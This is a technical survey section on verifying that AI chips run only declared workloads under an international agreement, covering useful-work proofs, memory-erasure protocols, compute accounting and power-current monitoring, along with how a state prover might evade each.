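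Monfared and colleagues describe their measurements as heuristic indicators of use, not proofs. They did not set thresholds for when a chip is too slow or measure how often their probes would miss hidden work or wrongly flag an honest prover. They also leave open how a prover might adapt. If solving times are exponentially distributed, the average over 300 puzzles has a standard error of about 6 per cent, so an experiment of that size couldn't reliably detect a hidden program that slowed the answers by 2 or 3 per cent.

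The comparison was also easier than the one a verifier would usually face, because an idle chip is quite different from one running a language model. A verifier would often know that the chip was running a declared model and would have to work out whether a second program was running too. To do this, it would need to know how much the declared model alone should slow the answers, which varies with the number of users and the length of their questions.

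The probes are weak against outsourcing as well. Monfared and colleagues suggest identifying the type of GPU from its characteristic rounding errors, which would expose a prover that sent the work to a different type of chip. They accept that the prover could still send it to another GPU of the same model. That may be fine for a customer who only wants to know what kind of chip is doing the work, but for a verifier looking for hidden capacity, it means the declared chip could be doing something else. The paper also rates the difficulty of outsourcing matrix puzzles inconsistently, as medium in a table and very high in the text.

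### Filler that is worth doing

A conventional filler uses all the spare capacity to compute answers nobody wants. Dwork and Naor regretted this waste in 1992 and hoped somebody would find a useful pricing function. Jakobsson and Juels proposed *bread pudding protocols*, named after the dish made from stale bread, in which the verifier reuses the work done for the proof. In their example, the puzzles are pieces of the work needed to mint coins in MicroMint, an electronic payment scheme. Many untrusted computers can do the minting without being able to steal the coins.

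Most later work on *proofs of useful work* concerns cryptocurrencies, whose users compete for rewards by solving puzzles. *Ofelimos*, by Fitzi, Kiayias and colleagues, describes a dilemma in early designs. An attacker can choose problems that it finds easy or has already solved if the system accepts a wide range of real problems, but the answers may be worthless if it accepts only problems with a fixed structure. Primecoin's users, for example, search for certain sequences of prime numbers that hardly anybody needs.

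In 2017 Ball and colleagues published a scheme in which participants chose their own problems. But to prove it had solved one problem, a participant had to solve many others, and in 2018 the researchers withdrew their claim that the work was useful. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, wrote in 2019 that proof of useful work was "probably not feasible".

In Ofelimos, from 2022, participants search for good solutions to problems that clients submit, such as timetabling. Each participant first hashes random strings until it finds a sufficiently small hash, which becomes the starting point of its search, so it can't pick a starting point that makes the search easy. After the search, one more hash decides whether the participant wins. The participant then produces a short proof that it searched correctly, so nobody else has to repeat the work.

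The initial hashing takes as much effort as the longest possible search, so at most half of the computing is useful. Fitzi and colleagues also had to adapt the search method to the blockchain, which made it less efficient than the alternatives. In their tests, it needed about twice as many steps as WalkSAT, a standard program for such problems. Together, these losses mean that about a quarter of the work is useful.

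Komargodski and colleagues claim to have removed nearly all of this waste for matrix multiplication. In their scheme, the prover multiplies two matrices, X and Y, that it wanted to multiply anyway:

1. The prover receives a fresh random seed and hashes it together with X and Y. From the result it generates two matrices of random noise, E and F.
2. It multiplies X + E by Y + F, working through them in small square tiles.
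3. It hashes the running totals from this multiplication. If the hash is small enough, the prover has found a valid proof, as in an ordinary hash puzzle.
4. It subtracts the effect of the noise, which leaves the product XY.

If the noise matrices E and F were completely random, removing them would take two more full multiplications. An honest prover would have to do three multiplications, while one that didn't need XY could do one and have the same chance of a valid proof. The scheme therefore builds each noise matrix by multiplying a tall, thin matrix by a short, wide one, so that removing the noise takes much less computation. For 16,384 × 16,384 matrices and 128 × 128 tiles, creating and removing the noise takes about 5 per cent as many operations as the multiplication itself.

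But this simpler noise creates a shortcut. A prover could fill X and Y with zeros, leaving only E times F, which is quick to calculate. The scheme therefore hashes the running totals and not just the final result. Komargodski and colleagues conjecture that nobody can produce all these totals much faster than by multiplying tile by tile. If they are right, multiplying zeros takes as long as multiplying anything else, and fast methods such as Strassen's would offer little help with the same tiles. They give reasons for the conjecture but no proof.

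They also claim that the overhead becomes negligible as the matrices grow. In practice, the overhead will depend on how efficiently the prover can hash the running totals, which come to about two million tiles in the example above. In the basic version, the verifier checks a proof by repeating the whole computation, but it has to do this only for the few proofs that win.

### Whether useful filler keeps forbidden work out

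Proofs of useful work solve a different problem from the verifier's. A cryptocurrency requires everyone's work to be equally hard, whatever the work is for, but the verifier has to rule out a secret training run. If the prover may choose its own matrices, it can use the ones from that training run. Every proof would then be valid and the chip fully occupied, even though the filler work was the forbidden training.

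Such a scheme could even make violations cheaper. Komargodski and colleagues want GPU owners to offset the cost of their AI training by earning cryptocurrency from the multiplications it involves. A prover could earn the same reward for training it had promised not to do.

The verifier has to control the content of the filler as well as its difficulty. It could choose the work itself, as in a bread pudding protocol, and take the results. The prover would then be working for its rival, and might object to that more than to doing useless work. The two sides could instead agree on a public project, such as modelling proteins, and give the results to everybody. They would have to make sure that neither gained a military or commercial advantage from it. They would also need a way to check the answers with little computation and a good estimate of how much computation each answer takes, and few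 scientific programs offer both.

The construction might be more valuable for the declared program than for the filler. If every matrix multiplication on a chip could yield a proof, the verifier could estimate how much multiplying the chip had done from the number of valid proofs, with a relative error of 1/√n as for hash puzzles. It would no longer have to rely entirely on its estimate of how much computation the declared program needs. It would still have to check that the matrices came from the declared program, for instance by re-executing a sample, and fill any remaining capacity with matrices generated from its own seeds.

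In November 2024, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rated proofs of work as highly feasible, with less than a year of development, for confirming that machines declared to be mining cryptocurrency are doing so. It rated their feasibility as medium, with two to six years of development, for confirming other common uses of AI chips. The construction by Komargodski and colleagues, which appeared five months later, is a step towards this second use. Both ratings are for proving what a computer is running, not for using filler tasks to show that it is running nothing else.

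## Filling memory so that nothing else can be stored

A hidden program needs memory as well as processor time. It can release a processor instantly, but it has to keep its data somewhere. The weights of an AI model with 70 billion parameters, for example, fill 140 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, nearly twice what one H100 can hold. Training such a model typically takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or 1.1 terabytes, because the chips also keep a more precise copy of each weight, its latest adjustment and two running averages.

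The verifier can occasionally make the prover overwrite everything its machines store, instead of keeping the processors busy all the time. A secret training run would then lose its progress unless the prover had first saved a copy elsewhere, and network taps would record the traffic if the prover brought that copy back. Overwriting would therefore also disrupt a project whose data never leave the servers, which taps alone would miss.

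### Proof of secure erasure

A *proof of secure erasure* is a protocol for showing that a device has overwritten its memory. Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik proposed the first in 2010 for cheap devices such as sensors, which malware can easily infect and which have no secure hardware. The protocol doesn't have to make the old data unrecoverable in a forensic laboratory. It only has to leave no room for them. Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024), in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, study protocols with three steps:

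1. The prover fills its memory with random-looking data that the verifier has specified.
2. The verifier asks for the contents of randomly chosen locations, one at a time, and times each answer.
3. The verifier accepts the proof only if every answer is correct and arrives before the deadline.

The data filling the memory must be incompressible, or the prover could compress them and use the freed space. Random data meet this requirement, but a trained model's weights can be compressed somewhat without loss. The deadline for returning a value must be long enough for the prover to look it up in memory but too short to recalculate it or fetch it from elsewhere.

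By the sampling formula, a prover that is missing 1 per cent of the data passes 1,000 random queries with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. Detecting a smaller gap takes more queries. If a server has 16 terabytes of memory and disk and the prover keeps 1 gigabyte free for other data, the verifier needs about 48,000 queries for a 95 per cent chance of detecting the gap. At a millisecond each, the queries take less than a minute.

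### Sending the data or generating them on the device

The simplest way to fill a device is to send it as much random data as it can hold. In Perito and Tsudik's protocol, the device then returns a hash of all the data, using the last bits to arrive as the key. Because the key arrives last, the device can't hash the data as they come in and throw them away.

A prover that discards random data can't recalculate it, however fast its processors are. Bursuc and colleagues prove that one of their protocols, which sends the prover random data, is secure without assuming anything about hash functions or the prover's computing power. However, sending so much data is slow. A full rack of current AI servers can store about 500 terabytes, and filling it over a link that carries 400 gigabits a second would take two to three hours, according to samdorey's *Memory Wipes*, which describes tests by the engineering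 company Amodo Design in 2026.

Alternatively, the verifier sends a short random seed, and the prover calculates the data from it. The speed of the link then hardly matters, but the prover can delete some of the data and recalculate it when the verifier asks, so the method must make recalculation slow. Dziembowski, Kazana and Wichs published such a protocol in 2011, but doubling the memory quadrupled the computation. Karvelas and Kiayias published a much faster one in 2014, but they could only prove that it erased 1/32 of the memory.

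In *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols*, Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2025) ran seven of these protocols on three small microcontrollers. All seven were feasible, though they could take several seconds on slow devices. None was best in every setting, and connection speed mattered more than the theory had suggested. The largest device had 440 kilobytes of memory, while an AI server has millions of times as much.

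### A graph of dependent hashes

If the prover fills each location with a hash of the seed and the location's number, it can recalculate any value with a single hash, so it needn't store any of them. If each value is instead a hash of the one before, the prover can keep every hundredth value, which leaves 99 per cent of its memory free, and recalculate any other with at most 99 hashes, which take a few microseconds.

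Bursuc and colleagues use a more tangled arrangement. They start with a *directed acyclic graph*, a set of points joined by one-way arrows that never lead back to where they started. Each point v gets a label:

L(v) = H(v, L(p₁), …, L(pₖ))

Here H is a hash function and p₁ to pₖ are the points with arrows leading to v. The prover calculates all the labels but keeps only some of them, one for each block of memory. It overwrites the rest as it goes.

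The graph has to be *depth-robust*. Let μ be the number of labels the prover should keep, and suppose it stores only s labels, chosen from anywhere in the graph. At least μ − s of the labels that the verifier may ask for then lie at the end of a path of at least γ points, none of which the prover has stored. To recalculate one of these labels, the prover has to work along the whole path and, as with a delay function, extra processors can't shorten the wait. If the prover can do at most q consecutive hashes before the deadline, it can't recalculate the label in time as long as:

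q < γ

The prover must also be able to calculate the labels *in place*, using hardly any more memory than the finished labels occupy. If the calculation needed a large working area, that area would be free afterwards and could hold something else. Bursuc and colleagues knew of no existing graph that met both requirements, so they designed one. Cryptographers had used similar graphs for *proofs of space*, in which a prover shows that it has set aside a certain amount of storage. That is easier because the proof doesn't have to rule out additional storage.

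Bursuc and colleagues give the example of a device with 100 kilobytes of memory and malware that needs at least 6. After 112 queries, the malware has less than one chance in 1,000 of surviving undetected. For the 2024 paper they tested only the first step, on a desktop computer. Their prototype took a quarter of a second to calculate the labels for 32 kilobytes. They estimated that 128 timed queries over Bluetooth would take about ten seconds.

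### Wiping an AI server

Amodo first tried the graph method on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a credit card, and then on a server with Nvidia H200s, which are H100s with more memory. According to samdorey, it used one hash function for the server's main memory and another for the GPUs' memory. Each function runs fastest on the processor whose memory it fills, which makes it harder for either type of processor to recalculate data missing from the other's memory.

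Filling 130 gibibytes (about 140 gigabytes) of main memory takes 4.4 billion labels of 32 bytes each. With one graph for the whole memory, the prover has to calculate 9.1 trillion labels, about 2,084 for each one it keeps. At the 40.9 million hashes a second that Amodo measured, this would take about 61 hours. These figures are corrected, because an earlier version of the post left out part of the requirement that the prover keep only labels that are hard to recalculate.

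One huge graph is much stronger than it needs to be. If the deadline is 1 millisecond, the prover has time for only 40,900 hashes. The path length γ has to be a power of two in this design, so 65,536, the next power of two above 40,900, is enough. Amodo therefore split the memory into chunks of at least 65,536 labels, or about 2 megabytes, and gave each chunk its own graph.

Filling memory in chunks saves time in two ways. First, small graphs need fewer temporary labels. According to a formula in Bursuc and colleagues' paper, a graph that fills 2ᵏ blocks takes about 2(k² + k + 3) hashes per block, or 550 for a chunk of this size. Second, different parts of the processor can fill different chunks at once, and Amodo used 32 parallel threads. If every thread kept up the measured rate, the two savings together would cut the time from 61 hours to about half an hour.

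Amodo scaled up its results to a GB200 compute tray, one shelf of a rack, which holds four of Nvidia's newer GPUs. Some of its figures are measurements and others are calculations:

| Task | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Wiping a Raspberry Pi | more than 1,900 of 2,000 megabytes of memory, and the whole attached drive | measured |
| Filling a 1-terabyte solid-state drive | about 1 hour 35 minutes | measured |
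| Wiping 130 gibibytes with one graph | about 61 hours | calculated from a measured hash rate |
| Wiping a GB200 tray without its disks | 43 minutes | scaled up from tests on the H200 server |
| Wiping a GB200 tray with 15 terabytes of disk | about 24 hours or more | scaled up from one drive |

The estimate of 43 minutes is rough because a GB200 tray has different processors from the server Amodo tested. It also leaves out the queries, which Amodo had not yet timed. The slow part of the query phase is calculating the correct answers, but the verifier can do this in advance and only for the chunks it plans to ask about.

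The disk estimate is less certain. The manufacturer advertised a writing speed of 4,000 megabytes a second for the drive Amodo tested, but the speed dropped sharply after about 12 gigabytes and averaged 160 over the whole terabyte. Newer drives will probably sustain higher speeds. The estimate also assumes that the drives are filled one after another. If the 15 terabytes were on eight drives that could all write at once, filling them at the same speed per drive would take about three hours.

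The machines can't do their declared work during a wipe. A 43-minute wipe every day would take up 3 per cent of the prover's working time, and a 24-hour wipe every week would take up 14 per cent. Amodo is considering partial wipes and data centres that keep storage separate from the processors. If the servers had no disks of their own, frequent wipes would take up little working time.

### What remains after a wipe

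The prover can't overwrite the program that does the overwriting, or the parts of the operating system and the drivers that this program needs. An ordinary program doesn't control which physical memory it fills. The operating system gives it virtual addresses and may move some of its data to disk, so the physical memory may not be full when it appears to be. Amodo therefore built its eraser into the core of a stripped-down version of Linux. When the eraser took memory that the system needed, the machine crashed.

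According to samdorey, a minimal system should leave less than a gibibyte unwiped. This is a target, and Amodo still has to find out how much space the GPU drivers need. A gibibyte could hold a model with 2 billion parameters at 4 bits each, which is small by current standards. But a prover with 1,000 machines would have about a terabyte of unwiped memory in total, enough to store a trillion-parameter model at 8 bits per parameter, split across the machines. The verifier could also query the unwiped memory, since it knows what the operating system should contain, but some of that data changes while the system runs.

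Other parts of a data centre also store data. Network switches have their own memory, and solid-state drives contain more storage than they report because they need spare cells to replace worn-out ones. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* lists this inaccessible capacity among its open questions.

There is also a gap in the proof. The odds in Bursuc and colleagues' example apply to provers that never guess, which means that they calculate only hashes belonging to the graph and always answer correctly. Against all other provers, the proof counts each label as slightly shorter than it is. If there are m labels of w bits each, the effective length is:

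w − log₂ m − log₂ q

With Amodo's figures for 130 gibibytes, this is 256 − 32 − 15, or 209 bits. The proof then guarantees only that the prover has overwritten about four-fifths of the memory. The gap may come from a weakness in the proof rather than in the protocol, and longer labels would shrink it. Bursuc and colleagues leave closing it to future work.

### Data on a nearby machine

A correct answer shows that the prover has the right data somewhere. The prover could store the data on a nearby server, forward each query there, and use the wiped machine's memory for a forbidden program. Early protocols ruled this out by assuming that the device was isolated. Bursuc and colleagues assume only that any helper is too far away to answer within the deadline. The helper can be arbitrarily powerful and can assist the prover between queries.

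Whether a deadline can exclude a helper depends on how long data take to arrive. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* gives these figures:

| Where the data are | Time to read them |
|---|---|
| Main memory of the same server | about 0.07 to 0.2 microseconds |
| Memory of another server, over a fast network | about 1 to 2 microseconds |
| A very fast solid-state drive | about 3 to 6 microseconds |

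Amodo assumed a deadline of 1 millisecond, which it regards as a safe overestimate of the time needed for an honest answer. This deadline protects against recalculation, but only by a modest margin, because a prover with a processor 1.6 times as fast could do 65,536 hashes in that time. It doesn't protect against a helper, because a millisecond is at least 500 times as long as the prover needs to read another server's memory, and long enough for a signal to travel to a building 90 kilometres away and back.

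To exclude the server next door, the verifier has to detect an extra delay of about a microsecond. According to the working paper, this is possible if the timing device is right at the server's network connection. With well-tuned software, the connection's delays vary by only tens to low hundreds of nanoseconds, so an extra microsecond or two should stand out. But the paper's author knows of no demonstration that network timing can distinguish one server's memory from another's.

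Shorter deadlines would also make wiping faster. A prover with only 2 microseconds can do about 80 hashes, so chunks of 128 labels would be large enough. By the same formula, each label would take about 120 hashes instead of 550.

The working paper uses the term *response-time domain* for a group of memory locations that the verifier can't tell apart by timing. The prover has to wipe everything in such a domain at once. Suppose two linked servers have 2 terabytes of memory each and the prover wants to keep 1 terabyte of secret data. If the prover wipes one server at a time, it can keep the secret data on the second server while wiping the first, then move the data to the first before wiping the second. Both servers pass, and the prover still has its data. If the prover has to wipe both together, it must store 4 terabytes of required data in 4 terabytes of memory, which leaves no room for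 the secret data. Moving data between two disks in one machine works the same way.

Wiping many machines together needn't take longer than wiping one, since each can generate its own data, but they all have to stop work at the same time. If the verifier can't tell a data centre's servers apart, the whole site has to go offline, because any machines still serving customers could store the secret data. The alternative is to unplug the cables between groups of machines and wipe one group at a time. The verifier then has to make sure the prover can't move data into a wiped group when somebody reconnects it.

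### Programs that check themselves

Timed tests of memory are older than proofs of secure erasure. In *software-based attestation*, the verifier doesn't wipe a device's memory but checks that it holds the right program. In 2004 Seshadri, Perrig and colleagues published SWATT, in which the device reads its own memory in a random order set by the verifier. From this it calculates a checksum, a short number that depends on everything it has read. If malware has replaced part of the memory, it has to intercept reads of that part and supply the original contents, which takes extra time.

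Other researchers later found several ways to defeat SWATT. Trujillo-Rasua's *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) mentions a more general objection, that unpredictable network delays make tight time limits impractical at a distance. *Memory-printing*, from 2010, fills a device's free working memory with pseudorandom data in a scattered order, which forces any malware into slower flash storage. Its designers preferred to time the device from a SIM card inside it, because network delays varied too much.

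*SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2023) applies this approach to AI chips. The verifier runs in a protected area of the server's main processor, and its messages take only about 500 nanoseconds to reach the GPU. The GPU, an Nvidia A100, runs a program that calculates a checksum of itself. The program uses the arithmetic units and registers as fully as possible, so that any additional work slows it down.

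In the best version of the test by Ivanov and colleagues, the GPU repeats a loop of 428 instructions 100,000 times, which takes 0.4941 seconds on average and runs at 99 per cent of the chip's peak speed. They set the deadline at 0.4964 seconds, which a GPU running the unaltered loop would miss about once in 200 runs. They then imitated an attack by adding to the loop a single instruction that does nothing. Every run missed the deadline, but the fastest took 0.4966 seconds and missed it by only 0.2 milliseconds.

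That version did not protect against an attack in which a modified program computes the checksum from a clean copy of the original. When Ivanov and colleagues added this protection, the program used only 75 per cent of the chip's speed. They could raise this back to 100 per cent, but then the verifier needed between 8 and 39 minutes to check one result.

The test also works only if nobody has a faster way to calculate the checksum. Ivanov and colleagues had to write the GPU's instructions by hand, in a format that Nvidia doesn't document, and their code ran about 230 per cent faster than the best version from Nvidia's own tools. A state could put far more effort into finding a shortcut. SAGE is also meant for a different threat, an attacker who takes over the software remotely and can't touch the hardware. The verifier has to know exactly which GPU is in the machine and trust the main processor,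 but in a treaty the prover owns both. The checksum covers only half a megabyte of the A100's 40 gigabytes of memory, so the verifier learns almost nothing about the rest.

### Memory exhaustion protocols

A research note posted on LessWrong in December 2025 tries to turn memory tests into a general method for proving that a computer is running nothing else. It defines a *memory exhaustion protocol* as an exchange over a set period, after which the verifier decides whether to report the prover for a violation. Ideally, the verifier would very probably report a prover that computed anything except the agreed program during that period. The note describes this definition as too strict. For example, a prover running an AI model also learns the values in the model's middle layers, which seems harmless but is not the agreed output.

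The note begins with the simplest case, which is verifying that the prover is running no program. In its first model, the prover has one block of memory and there are no time limits. The verifier fills the memory with random data, which the prover has to preserve. The prover can then compute only what fits in the small space that remains. In theory it can do a little more, because *catalytic* computation uses full memory as working space and restores the contents afterwards. The author doubts that this would help the prover much.

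The second model has time limits, and the verifier sends less data because the prover generates the data itself. The prover then answers a series of audits, and each answer takes far too long if the prover has kept too little of the data. The audits also come so close together that an honest prover has time for nothing else. They therefore occupy the processor as well as the memory, whereas an ordinary proof of secure erasure is designed to occupy only the memory.

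A real server also has disks and an ordinary processor. The prover could move data to the disks, or have the ordinary processor answer the audits while the GPU does something else. The author thinks the verifier can probably prevent one of these evasions on an H100, but calls what is required to prevent the other "fairly dicey". The audits in the note use dot products, which multiply two lists of numbers pair by pair and add up the results. Dot products take very little arithmetic for each number the chip reads, so the GPU's matrix units help less than they would with a full matrix multiplication. The author recommends switching to matrix multiplication but hasn't worked out how, and nobody has tested the protocol on a real chip.

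The last part of the note extends the method to arbitrary programs. A declared program needs memory of its own, which the prover might use for something else. The proposed solution is roughly to keep the program's data scrambled so that they look like random filler to the prover. The prover runs the program in a form that can work on the scrambled data without revealing how to unscramble them.

This requires *program obfuscation*, which turns a program into one that does the same thing but hides how it works. The note assumes the strongest form, in which the obfuscated program reveals nothing except its outputs. Cryptographers have proved that this is impossible for programs in general. A weaker form, *indistinguishability obfuscation*, guarantees only that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs of the same size was obfuscated. The author thinks this may be enough, but it would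 add an enormous amount of computation.

The author only conjectures that this extension is secure, calls the analysis "plausibly false" and warns that the note probably contains major errors. The author also doubts that the problem needs a software solution. If the United States and China wanted to run one agreed model on a shared stock of chips, they could put the chips in a data centre in Greenland and have an American and a Chinese technician set up each one together. The author therefore recommends that researchers first look for cases in which no such simple arrangement would work.

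## Adding up declared use and measuring power from outside

Filler tasks and memory wipes take machines away from the work their owner bought them for. *Compute accounting* avoids this by using no filler, so W in the earlier equation is zero. The prover keeps its machines on ordinary work, and the verifier checks that work, adds it up and compares the total with the machines' capacity. The verifier doesn't have to account for every hour, as long as the unexplained remainder is too small for a violation. The method can therefore enforce a ban on large training runs, but it can't show that no small program ran.

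### A month on 10,000 accelerators

Suppose an agreement bans training runs of more than 10²⁵ operations, and a prover has 10,000 H100s. Over a 30-day month, these provide 7.2 million chip-hours. The prover's accounts might look like this:

| Use | How the verifier checks it | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| A permitted training run of 4.3 × 10²⁴ operations | re-executes a sample | 3,000,000 |
| A chatbot | re-executes a sample | 2,500,000 |
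| Customers' work on groups of 128 chips with slow outside links | inspects the network equipment | 1,000,000 |
| Nothing (chips switched off for repair) | reads the electricity meters | 400,000 |
| Unexplained | | 300,000 |
| Total | | 7,200,000 |

At its full theoretical speed, an H100 does about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ 16-bit operations an hour. The month's unexplained hours could therefore supply at most 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations, about a tenth of what a banned run needs. But a prover could save its progress at the end of each month and pass the limit in the tenth month. The verifier has to add up the unexplained hours across months, or use memory wipes to interrupt any hidden run.

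Declared use can also add up to the total when the labels are false. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives the example of a developer that claims to use 80 per cent of its computing to serve customers and 20 per cent for training, when the whole facility is working on one large training run. A developer could also present the stages of one long run as several unrelated runs. The proposed remedy is to count the operations at each accelerator and add those of any other accelerators whose data it used. Since a developer could disguise results from an earlier run as outside data, the system would also log any unexplained data and limit how much could build up.

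### Operations a program needs and operations a chip performs

The verifier can calculate how many operations a declared training run needs from the model's size and the amount of data. To enter the run in the accounts, it has to convert those operations into chip-hours, and most of the uncertainty comes from this conversion.

*Model FLOP utilisation* (MFU) is the number of operations the program needs, divided by the number the chips could have done in the same time at full theoretical speed. In the example, the run needed 4.3 × 10²⁴ operations and three million chip-hours could have supplied 10.7 × 10²⁴, so the MFU is 40 per cent. *Hardware FLOP utilisation* (HFU) uses the same divisor but counts all the operations the chips performed, including repeats.

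Training normally repeats some calculations. Backpropagation needs the intermediate values from when the data first go through the network (the forward pass), but storing them all takes a lot of memory. So developers often have the chips discard some of these values and recalculate them later, which is called *recomputation*.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of a developer that declares a training run of 10²⁵ operations when its chips actually performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. If the chips could have performed 2.5 × 10²⁵ in that time, the declared operations give an MFU of 40 per cent and the performed operations give an HFU of 60 per cent. Both figures are accurate, and the extra 5 × 10²⁴ operations are recomputation done to save memory. But a prover with enough memory to avoid recomputation could report the same figures and spend those operations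 on something else. A sensor that counted every operation would not detect this, because the total would be the same. Repeating the whole forward pass once adds only about a third to a training step, so a ratio of 1.5 should make a verifier suspicious, but a prover that kept the excess to a third could still divert a lot of computing during a large run.

A more efficient program creates the same problem. Suppose the verifier accepts an MFU of 40 per cent for the permitted run, but the prover's engineers have reached 50 per cent. The run then takes 2.4 million chip-hours, while the accounts still show 3 million. Including the unexplained hours, the prover now has 900,000 spare chip-hours a month, enough to pass the limit of 10²⁵ operations in a little over three months. This is the error B′ − B in the earlier equation.

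Such errors could be large. According to Baker and colleagues, an AI chip's utilisation can range from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, depending on the program, the hardware and how well engineers have matched the two. Training runs commonly reach a model FLOP utilisation (MFU) of about 50 per cent.

The third line of the accounts avoids this difficulty because those chips have outside links too slow for a large training run, no matter how efficiently they do their declared work.

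### Three ways to do the accounts

Baker and colleagues describe three methods. In the first, the verifier counts the hours each chip was active and assumes that the prover's software is efficient:

chip-hours accounted for = operations needed / (peak operations per hour × MFU)

The verifier sets both numbers in the denominator high, so that the prover gains nothing by being more efficient than expected. At an assumed MFU of 50 per cent, the permitted run accounts for 2.4 million chip-hours. If an honest prover reaches only 40 per cent, the run takes 3 million chip-hours, and the prover can't explain the other 600,000.

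To limit such false alarms, the verifier could assume the best MFU that anyone has reached on similar work, rather than the highest imaginable. It could also help the prover's engineers reach that figure, perhaps for a fee. This help would give technology to a rival, but Baker and colleagues point out that the possible gain is limited because good training runs already reach half the theoretical maximum. They also suggest that the verifier estimate the chips' peak speed for itself, because a manufacturer in the prover's country might understate it.

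The second method uses power readings to estimate how many operations the chips performed, and compares that with:

operations accounted for = operations needed × (HFU / MFU)

The strictest verifier sets the ratio of HFU to MFU at 1, which gives the prover no credit for recomputation. The prover then has to avoid recomputation, which makes training considerably less efficient. This doesn't make running a chatbot less efficient, because answering questions doesn't normally involve recomputation. For training, the strictest versions of the two methods contradict each other, because the first assumes the fastest way of training, which often includes recomputation, while the second assumes no recomputation.

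The same power reading can also fit different amounts of work, depending on the type of work. Suppose one server's readings are consistent with either 100 units of training or 200 units of chatbot work, and a second server's with either 200 units of training or 100 units of chatbot work. The prover could do 200 units of chatbot work on the first server and 200 units of training on the second, but declare 100 units of training on the first and 100 units of chatbot work on the second. The declaration would fit the readings, even though the prover had done 200 more units than it declared. Baker and colleagues would counter this by requiring the declared division of work between servers to be close to the most efficient one.

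In the third method, the verifier measures how power use varies over time and counts only the chip-hours whose power pattern matches the declared work. A prover might defeat this by doing the work in fewer hours while keeping the same pattern. The method could still support the first one, because a software improvement that raised the MFU might also change the pattern.

All three methods give the prover a reason to exaggerate its declared work. It could submit nearly the same work twice, include calculations in its program that the chips never perform, or design a model whose answers are easy to predict without running it. The verifier can look for near-duplicates, analyse the code and ask for a model's intermediate values as well as its answers. Baker and colleagues think useless calculations are the hardest of these to deal with. The verifier may need to obtain two versions of the program,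 one in a standard structure that is easy to inspect and one that runs at the claimed speed, and check that their outputs agree.

Re-execution shows which entries in the accounts are real, and accurate accounts in turn limit the computing that a prover could use to forge records. But measurement from outside would be imprecise even at its best. Keeping the margin of error small might require a sensor on every chip, and so millions of sensors. One per rack would be cheaper but less precise. Baker and colleagues think the approach is best suited to the early years of an agreement, before advances in software make small amounts of hidden computing dangerous.

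### Recognising permitted work by its electric current

Power patterns are easy to fake if the verifier has only a general idea of what training looks like. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* expects that a state could disguise training as chatbot work by running it perhaps 20 per cent slower, a delay the state could easily accept. The paper therefore suggests giving inspectors brief access to the prover's code so they can confirm that the chips are doing permitted work and record the chips' power use. After that, the inspectors only need to check that new readings match the recording.

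Tom Kimpson of the University of Melbourne tested this idea on one Nvidia H200 NVL in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, a preprint dated November 2026. He clamped a Rogowski coil, a loop that senses changes in current, around one of the chip's supply cables and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. All the AI work used one small language model with 168 million parameters.

The permitted work was reading prompts, writing answers and sitting idle. The prohibited work was training, done openly or disguised in one of five ways: alternating it with answering, running it at the same time as answering on the capacity the chatbot left spare, changing the timing of the training steps, padding the steps, or lowering the chip's power limit.

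Kimpson divided the recordings into five-second windows and described each with 25 numbers that capture the shape of the signal but not its strength. He then fitted a statistical model only to recordings of permitted work. The model repeatedly splits the data at random and gives a high score to any window that takes only a few splits to separate from the rest. He used a second set of permitted recordings to set the score above which the model would flag a window.

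The model flagged at least 99.9 per cent of training windows, including those with each of the five disguises. On a separate test day it flagged 0.6 per cent of the windows in which the chip was writing answers and 0.1 per cent of the idle ones. Kimpson also ran the model continuously, raising an alarm when it flagged three of five successive windows. This caught all 188 episodes of training hidden between stretches of chatbot work, with a median delay of 3 seconds. The shortest episode lasted 5.1 seconds.

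The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. That rate is very good for a single chip, but across 10,000 chips it would produce more than 1,000 false alarms an hour. The true rate is also uncertain, because the chip was busy for only 29 minutes of that time. The data from those 29 minutes are consistent with any rate up to about six false alarms an hour.

With this method, the verifier doesn't have to predict how the prover will disguise its training. Earlier studies fitted their models to labelled examples of training and permitted work. Kimpson reports that two of these, by Gargiulo and Kulp and by Rahman and Tajdari, reached 97 and 98 per cent accuracy, but that detection fell as low as 43 per cent for a disguise missing from the examples. When he fitted a model to Gargiulo and Kulp's data, including their disguised training, it misclassified all of his chip's prompt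 reading as training.

### When the reference recording is wrong

The weak point is the recording of permitted work, which the verifier has to make on the prover's own chips. A verifier would quickly notice some mistakes in these recordings. When Kimpson left prompt reading and idling out of both sets, the monitor's alarm was on for 99.97 per cent of the time the chip was idle.

Other mistakes give no sign that the monitor is failing. When he left idling out of the first set but kept it in the second, the idle windows got high scores, which raised the threshold for flagging. The monitor then missed all 188 hidden episodes and raised no alarms on permitted work, so it looked like a working monitor checking an honest prover.

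A prover could cause this deliberately by training while the inspectors make the recording. The second set contained 340 windows, or about 28 minutes. Adding 18 windows of training, a minute and a half, was enough to make the monitor miss the best-hidden training run completely. The threshold allowed 5 per cent of the windows in this set to score above it, so once training made up 5 per cent of them, the threshold rose to the level of the training scores. The first set took more training to corrupt. The monitor missed ordinary full training of the model when training made up 7 per cent of the set, but hiding the best-hidden run took 60 per cent.

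The verifier can test the monitor by running some training and checking whether it raises an alarm. This test exposed the monitor with the missing idle recordings, which flagged only 0.17 per cent of open training, but not the monitor corrupted by 18 windows, which flagged more than 99.6 per cent of open training and missed disguised training. A useful test therefore has to resemble permitted work as closely as the hidden work would. Inspectors also need to watch the prover throughout the recording and to record on several days, because a model built from a single session's recordings flagged 29 per cent of the same permitted work on other days.

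An alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared. The monitor stayed in alarm for nearly all the time the chip ran ordinary scientific-style calculations, and it also flagged training runs that discarded every change to the model. The verifier would have to investigate each alarm before accusing anyone.

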